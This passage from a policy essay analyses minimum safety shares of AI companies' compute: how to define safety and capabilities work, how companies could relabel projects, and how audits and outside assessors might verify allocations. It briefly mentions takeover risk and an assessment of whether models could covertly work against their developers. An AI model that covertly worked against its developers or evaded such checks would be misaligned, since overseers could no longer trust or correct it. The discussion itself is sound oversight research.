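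The break-even test doesn't show whether a programme is the right size. The first $2 billion of a $10 billion programme might achieve nearly everything, or $20 billion might be better still. Finding the best amount requires knowing what each additional dollar achieves, and the exponents in the minimal model stand for this same unknown. The test is also too easy to pass when the possible loss is very large. If the disaster is human extinction, almost any programme breaks even on paper, including one that would be useless in practice.

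A fixed amount works better as a target for a public programme than for a company. A government that wants a laboratory for testing dangerous models can work out what the staff and equipment will cost, and that cost doesn't double when the industry doubles in size. By ChinaTalk's estimate, the $10 billion is 17 to 40 times what Western philanthropists give to AI safety in a year. It is also about 1 percent of the $800 billion of chip capacity that Anthropic alone has signed up for. As a share of industry spending it would look trivial, and that would be misleading if the money paid for all the research that governments are well placed to do.

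Fixed amounts go out of date, however. If new capabilities create new safety work, an amount that was generous one year may be too small three years later, while a share grows with the company. OpenAI's pledge was a share of a past total, so it could go out of date in the same way.

### Shares and conditions

A fixed share is the simplest rule to state and is hard for a government to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a minimum share of compute for safety would apply equally to every leading company, whereas officials who judge each company's risks could punish one they disliked. But the group considers a constant percentage worse than well-run risk assessment. A constant limit on capabilities compute adds most of the extra time while systems are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time late in the takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and capable AI can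 help with safety research.

That seems to support a share that rises with capability, as in a simple form the 25 percent proposal does. Gan's model supports the opposite, a share that starts high and falls. The two positions are partly compatible, because Gan's takeoff begins only when AI can do all of a company's coding. A rule that raised safety's share sharply at that point and lowered it later would fit the model. Waiting to raise the share until systems were nearly as capable as the top experts would leave too little time to learn before the worst danger.

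The remaining disagreement is about whether better AI makes safety research more productive. In Gan's baseline, capabilities research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff because stronger models speed it up, but they don't speed up safety research. Gan also tests a threefold rise in safety research's productivity, which isn't enough to reverse the recommendation to favour safety early. A reversal is possible only if the rise is more than 3.16-fold. If stronger models helped safety research as much as capabilities research, the rise would exceed that threshold, and the case for spending early would be much weaker. A regulator can therefore expect to learn more about the right timing from experiments with AI agents that do alignment research than from any count of researchers.

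A government could also set conditions for safety without specifying a share. The AI Futures Project regards this as the best approach if the government does it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would enforce a ceiling on that probability, for example 1 percent a month. A compute minimum rewards only more safety research, whereas a company could also stay below this ceiling by choosing a slower but safer design or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

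The ceiling allows a lot of risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project itself calls the ceiling enormously high and says that even this might be very hard to achieve. The method also requires assessors who can credibly estimate the probability of something that has never happened, while the companies press them to lower the estimate.

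The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a condition that doesn't need an overall estimate of risk. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and compute away from that research. The company could use them instead to serve customers, develop new applications, make models safer or make society more resilient.

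This is attractive to people who doubt the danger, because it costs companies little unless the danger appears. The think tank says that near-term policies should be worth having even if AI never automates its own research, a test that the 70 and 25 percent minimums would probably fail. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say of their own proposal that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, particularly if governments regulate badly.

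The proposal's flexibility is also its main weakness as a way to fund safety. A company that passed a threshold could move all the freed compute to serving paying customers. This would slow the risky research but produce no new safety knowledge, so the company would be no better prepared when it resumed that research. Dean and Larsen's cap on capabilities compute has the same weakness unless something also determines where the rest of the compute goes.

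| Proposal | What it fixes | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's twelve-stage plan | A safety share that falls from over a third to 5% of compute | From the point where AI can do all of a company's coding |
| AI Futures Project, compute minimums | 70% of compute for customers, 25% for published safety research | From about the same point, with trials earlier |
| The November 2026 proposal | 25% of compute for safety | From a set score on Epoch's index |
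| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | For example, 1% existential risk per company per month | Once competent assessors exist |
| Institute for Progress | Thresholds for risky research, but no share | When a company passes a threshold |
| RAND | A national programme of $10 billion | Independent of company budgets |

A risk ceiling and a minimum safety share can each make up for the other's weaknesses. A risk ceiling makes a company deal with the dangers of the next few months, but the AI Futures Project concedes that it may give too little reason to do research that pays off years later. A minimum share would support that research, but it can't stop a company that meets it from releasing a dangerous model. A modest minimum share combined with a strict risk ceiling therefore looks better than a large share alone, and it depends less on knowing the right percentage.

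The minimum could start before anyone settles the thresholds. The AI Futures Project recommends testing a minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, mainly to work out the rules on publication. A 5 percent minimum would require little of Anthropic, whose safety research took roughly 4 percent of its total compute, judging by the week in July 2026. To meet it, Anthropic would have to increase its safety compute by about a quarter and publish the results.

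## Defining and checking a safety share

A minimum safety share gives a company a reason to change what it calls safety research. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have to meet it as a target. Anthropic had no target to meet when it published its 6 percent figure, so it was free to count as capabilities compute any compute that served both purposes equally. That rule would make it harder for a company to reach a required 20 percent.

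### Relabelling

Suppose a company must raise the safety share of its research compute from 6 to 20 percent. It can relabel some of its dual-use projects as safety research, or it can move chips to safety research.

| | At the start | After renaming | After moving chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that serves only safety | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Dual-use work | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Work that serves only capabilities | 70 | 70 | 56 |
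| Dual-use work that the company calls safety | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Reported safety share | 6% | 20% | 20% |

If the company moves the chips, it gives up a fifth of the compute it used purely for capabilities. Renaming requires it to give up nothing and changes nobody's work, but an outsider who sees only the reported share can't tell which the company did.

The company can raise its reported safety share without lying. A manager who needs 14 more units can ask every team which of its projects make models safer, and the teams will find some, because a model that follows instructions more closely is usually a little safer as well as more useful.

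A target can also distort real safety work. If the safety team learned to run the same experiments on half the chips, its share would fall from 6 to about 3 percent. A company close to its minimum might therefore prefer experiments that need many chips to ones that need few, or repeat old tests on more chips.

A company could try to justify labeling a project as safety research by showing that it raised a model's score on a safety benchmark. Richard Ren and colleagues showed in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing* why that isn't enough. For dozens of models, they combined scores on tests of general ability, such as knowledge and reasoning, into one capabilities score per model. Then they measured how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with the capabilities score. Where the correlation is strong, a company can raise its safety score just by building a more capable model and then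 present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including scores on a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores on others, such as some tests of social bias, did not. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, the more capable models looked more dangerous.

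A benchmark whose scores rise with general capability can still measure something worthwhile, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better whatever the reason. But developers would probably have made that improvement anyway, so it is poor evidence of extra effort on safety. The 2024 test also applies to benchmarks rather than projects, so it can't be used to classify a company's chip use as safety or capabilities.

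### Which compute counts as capabilities work

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start from the other side and define capabilities work instead of safety work. They want a definition that a law or a voluntary agreement could use to limit the compute companies spend on improving AI. It has to meet three requirements:

1. A large cut in the compute for capabilities work should slow AI progress a lot.
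2. This should remain true even if companies change or redescribe their activities to avoid the label.
3. The definition should be fairly simple to apply, so that reasonable experts mostly agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capabilities.

The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they think companies should be able to use the rest of their compute to make AI safer, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt some kinds of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If those two exemptions made the definition too hard to apply, they would consider dropping one or both.

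When a case is doubtful, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than exempt real capabilities work. This makes sense for a cap. A company whose safety project is counted as capabilities loses a little of its allowance, but if the definition wrongly exempts a kind of capabilities work, the company can move as much compute as it likes into that work.

Three invented projects show how the definition might work. In the first, researchers train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. This looks like narrow safety work, so it probably wouldn't count as capabilities work. It probably would count if the company also used the probe to choose training data that made its next model better at mathematics.

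In the second project, a company builds agents that can do alignment research, as OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped to do. Building them would almost certainly count as capabilities work, because an agent that can design and run alignment experiments can run other machine learning experiments too. But once the agents existed, the company could probably exempt the compute they used on a narrow safety question, so part of the same programme would count as capabilities work and part as safety work.

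The third project adapts an existing model to a hospital's record system. This is narrow product development, which wouldn't count as capabilities work, but it isn't safety research either. Subtracting the capabilities share from 100 percent would therefore overstate the safety share.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. If a theorist uses a hundredth of a percent of the company's chips, classifying her work as safety or capabilities hardly affects the total, although it would matter in a headcount of a small team.

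Erring towards counting work as capabilities research suits a cap on that research better than a minimum safety share. Under a minimum, safety work that also makes models more useful, such as training on human feedback, would not count towards the company's share. A company might then neglect valuable dual-use research in favour of projects that are easier to classify but less likely to prevent harm.

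### People, money and compute as things to check

Payroll records can show how many people a company employs, but not what they work on. An auditor would have to rely on job titles, which the company can change, or on interviews and time records.

Spending is easier to check than headcount in one respect, because financial auditors already check a company's total spending and companies can be punished for false accounts. But the accounts needn't show how much went to safety, and the company has a lot of discretion over how to divide shared costs. Suppose a safety team studies a model that cost $1 billion to train. If the company charged a tenth of the training cost to the safety budget, reported safety spending would rise by $100 million even if the team did no additional research.

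Outsiders can measure compute through technical quantities such as operations per second, memory and the connections between machines. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this among the reasons for basing verification on compute, along with the small number of companies that have enough of it. An auditor can also look up the code and data behind a computing job, whereas a researcher's thinking leaves no comparable record.

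These advantages make compute the best of the three for checking a total, and probably for checking how a company divides it. Some safety research needs few chips, so a company would give a fairer picture by publishing a headcount alongside its compute share.

### From logged jobs to a published percentage

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies should regularly report how they use their compute, with separate figures for AI research, safety research and serving outside users, and that outside auditors should check the reports. Lifland considers audited reporting necessary for nearly every plan to slow AI development short of switching off the chips, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. Hidden compute would also distort a safety share. If a company reported using 10 units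 of compute for safety out of 100 but secretly used another 100 for capabilities, its real share would be 5 percent instead of 10.

Dean and Larsen worked out how such reports could be made, in a scheme with five main operations.

The company records every computing job in a database, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also records the code and data. If an agent started the job, the company records which agent, so an auditor can trace work that no employee launched directly. For model use, it records whether the results feed into training.

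**Converting.** A new chip can do far more work in an hour than an old one, so the company converts all its chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. Suppose it has 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones that are three times as fast, and it gives safety researchers 500 of the old ones. They then have 25 percent of the chips but only 12.5 percent of the compute.

AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule, dual-use projects count as capabilities work, though many edge cases remain. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, for example because machines were down or new racks were not yet running.

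**Publishing.** The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, conversion ratios, estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, with projects that use more compute more likely to be selected.

**Verifying.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample would be a good defence against large-scale renaming. In the earlier example, 14 of the 20 units reported as safety were dual-use, so about 21 of 30 sampled projects would be renamed ones. Small-scale renaming would be harder to catch. If only 1 of the 20 units were dual-use, a sample of 30 would include at least one renamed project about 79 percent of the time, assuming the projects are small. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

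Dean and Larsen illustrate their scheme with two invented disclosures, one from a company that isn't pacing its work and one from a company that is. Capabilities work takes 66 percent of compute in the first and 20 percent in the second.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
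| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Models that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that isn't capabilities work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1 percent is the difference between the total of 20 and the 19 for research. Of the 46 percentage points that pacing frees, 32 go to customers and only 7 to research that isn't capabilities work. That research still grows from about 6 percent of research compute to 37 percent. A company could therefore pass the one-third mark mainly by cutting its capabilities research, while using most of the freed chips to earn money.

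Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use it to introduce stronger rules.

Dean and Larsen don't claim that the basic audit would be good enough to verify a slowdown. Once a company benefited from reporting a low number, executives might mislead the auditor, staff might hide work from their own leaders, and projects might drift into the wrong category without anyone intending to deceive. They argue that with additional measures, an auditor could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. This is their own estimate for a scheme that had not been tried, and they say they published the proposal quickly and aren't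 very confident in any single detail.

If the 6 percent refers to a company's total compute, an error of that size would be tolerable when checking a cap on capabilities work. A company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities might really use 26 percent, which is still far below 66 percent. But the same error would be larger than the share for all non-capabilities research in the first invented disclosure. Auditors may therefore be able to confirm a large cut in capabilities work well before they can confirm a small safety share.

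### Who could do the checking

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations to work inside the company as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said this would also support its commitment under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to independent assessment of its safety controls.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

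None of these assignments covers how OpenAI divides its staff, money or compute. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they also don't cover whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge runs until July 2027, so outsiders will be working inside the company during the pledge's last year, but checking it won't be part of their job.

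The assessors' current access would also be too limited for a good compute audit. In September Sam Altman promised assessors employee-like access. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An auditor looking for renamed projects would need to talk to the engineers who worked on them, including any OpenAI would rather not put forward.

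Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. Old messages could show whether a team had called a project safety research before it had a target to meet. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

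One of Apollo's terms would suit a compute audit. According to thezvi, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an engineer told an auditor that a "safety" project had helped to train the next product, the auditor could look for proof in the logs or, if the company refused to confirm the claim, report the refusal.

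Auditors also have limited time. Two METR staff members and a third researcher who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A compute auditor would face the same problem with a log of every job at a large company, and would probably do better to check a random sample carefully than to have agents skim everything.

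Anthropic's plans come closer to covering resource shares. Anthropic says outside evaluators from several organisations will monitor its compute figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. That would let them check the 6 percent figure. They would need permission to question Anthropic's definitions as well as its arithmetic, because most of the room for exaggeration is in the definitions.

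SB 53, a California law, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to disclose how they divide their compute. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies report their safety shares in these frameworks as a first step, because publishing false information there can bring a penalty. They want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to financial reports or a dedicated regulation, where a false figure would create greater legal liability.

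The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which alone would hardly deter a company that spends billions of dollars a year on compute from overstating its safety share. Companies may also treat a legal filing as a formality. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another to use in practice.

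An assessor and legally required disclosure would work better together than either would alone. An assessor can find out what a project was for, but may have to negotiate with the company for access. A law can require every large developer to report in the same form, but officials who never see the logs couldn't tell whether a report was true.

### What a checkable commitment must state

A company that wants outsiders to be able to check its promise has to settle seven things besides the percentage. The examples in the table are for an invented company that promises 20 percent.

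| Element | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The total of which the company takes the share | All compute used for research and development in the current quarter, including rented chips, in a common unit |
| Period | When the promise starts and ends, and how often the company must meet it | Every quarter from January 2027 to December 2029 |
| Recipient | Which work may use the compute | Research by any team on preventing severe misuse or loss of control, but not the routine running of filters and monitors |
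| Rule for dual-use work | How to count projects that also advance capabilities | All of a project's compute counts as capabilities if the project makes models more capable in general |
| Publication | What the public sees, and when | The share, the method and 30 randomly chosen projects, one month after each quarter |
| Verifier | Who checks the figures, and with what access | An outside auditor who can read all the logs and speak to any employee |
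| Consequence | What happens if the company falls short | The company gives the missing compute to outside safety researchers within six months |

OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered the first three elements, but ambiguously, and none of the other four.

Some of these choices affect one another. A company that had to reach 20 percent every week could miss its target whenever it started a large training run, while a quarterly average would smooth out such swings. A yearly average would let the company postpone nearly all its safety work until December, which might be too late to affect the models it had released that year.

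The dual-use rule also determines how hard a given percentage is to reach. Under the strict rule in the table, 20 percent would be difficult, and a company might reasonably ask for a lower number in return. If half of each dual-use project counted as safety, the company in the renaming example would start at 18 percent and could reach 20 by moving two units from pure capabilities work to safety.

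The penalty for missing the target has to cost the company at least as much as it saves by falling short. If the company spends $6 billion a year on research compute and gives safety 15 percent instead of 20, it keeps $300 million of compute for other work. A $1 million fine would barely reduce that gain, but having to hand over the missing compute would cancel it. The penalty for a false report must be larger still, or a company that missed its target would do better to hide the shortfall than to admit it.
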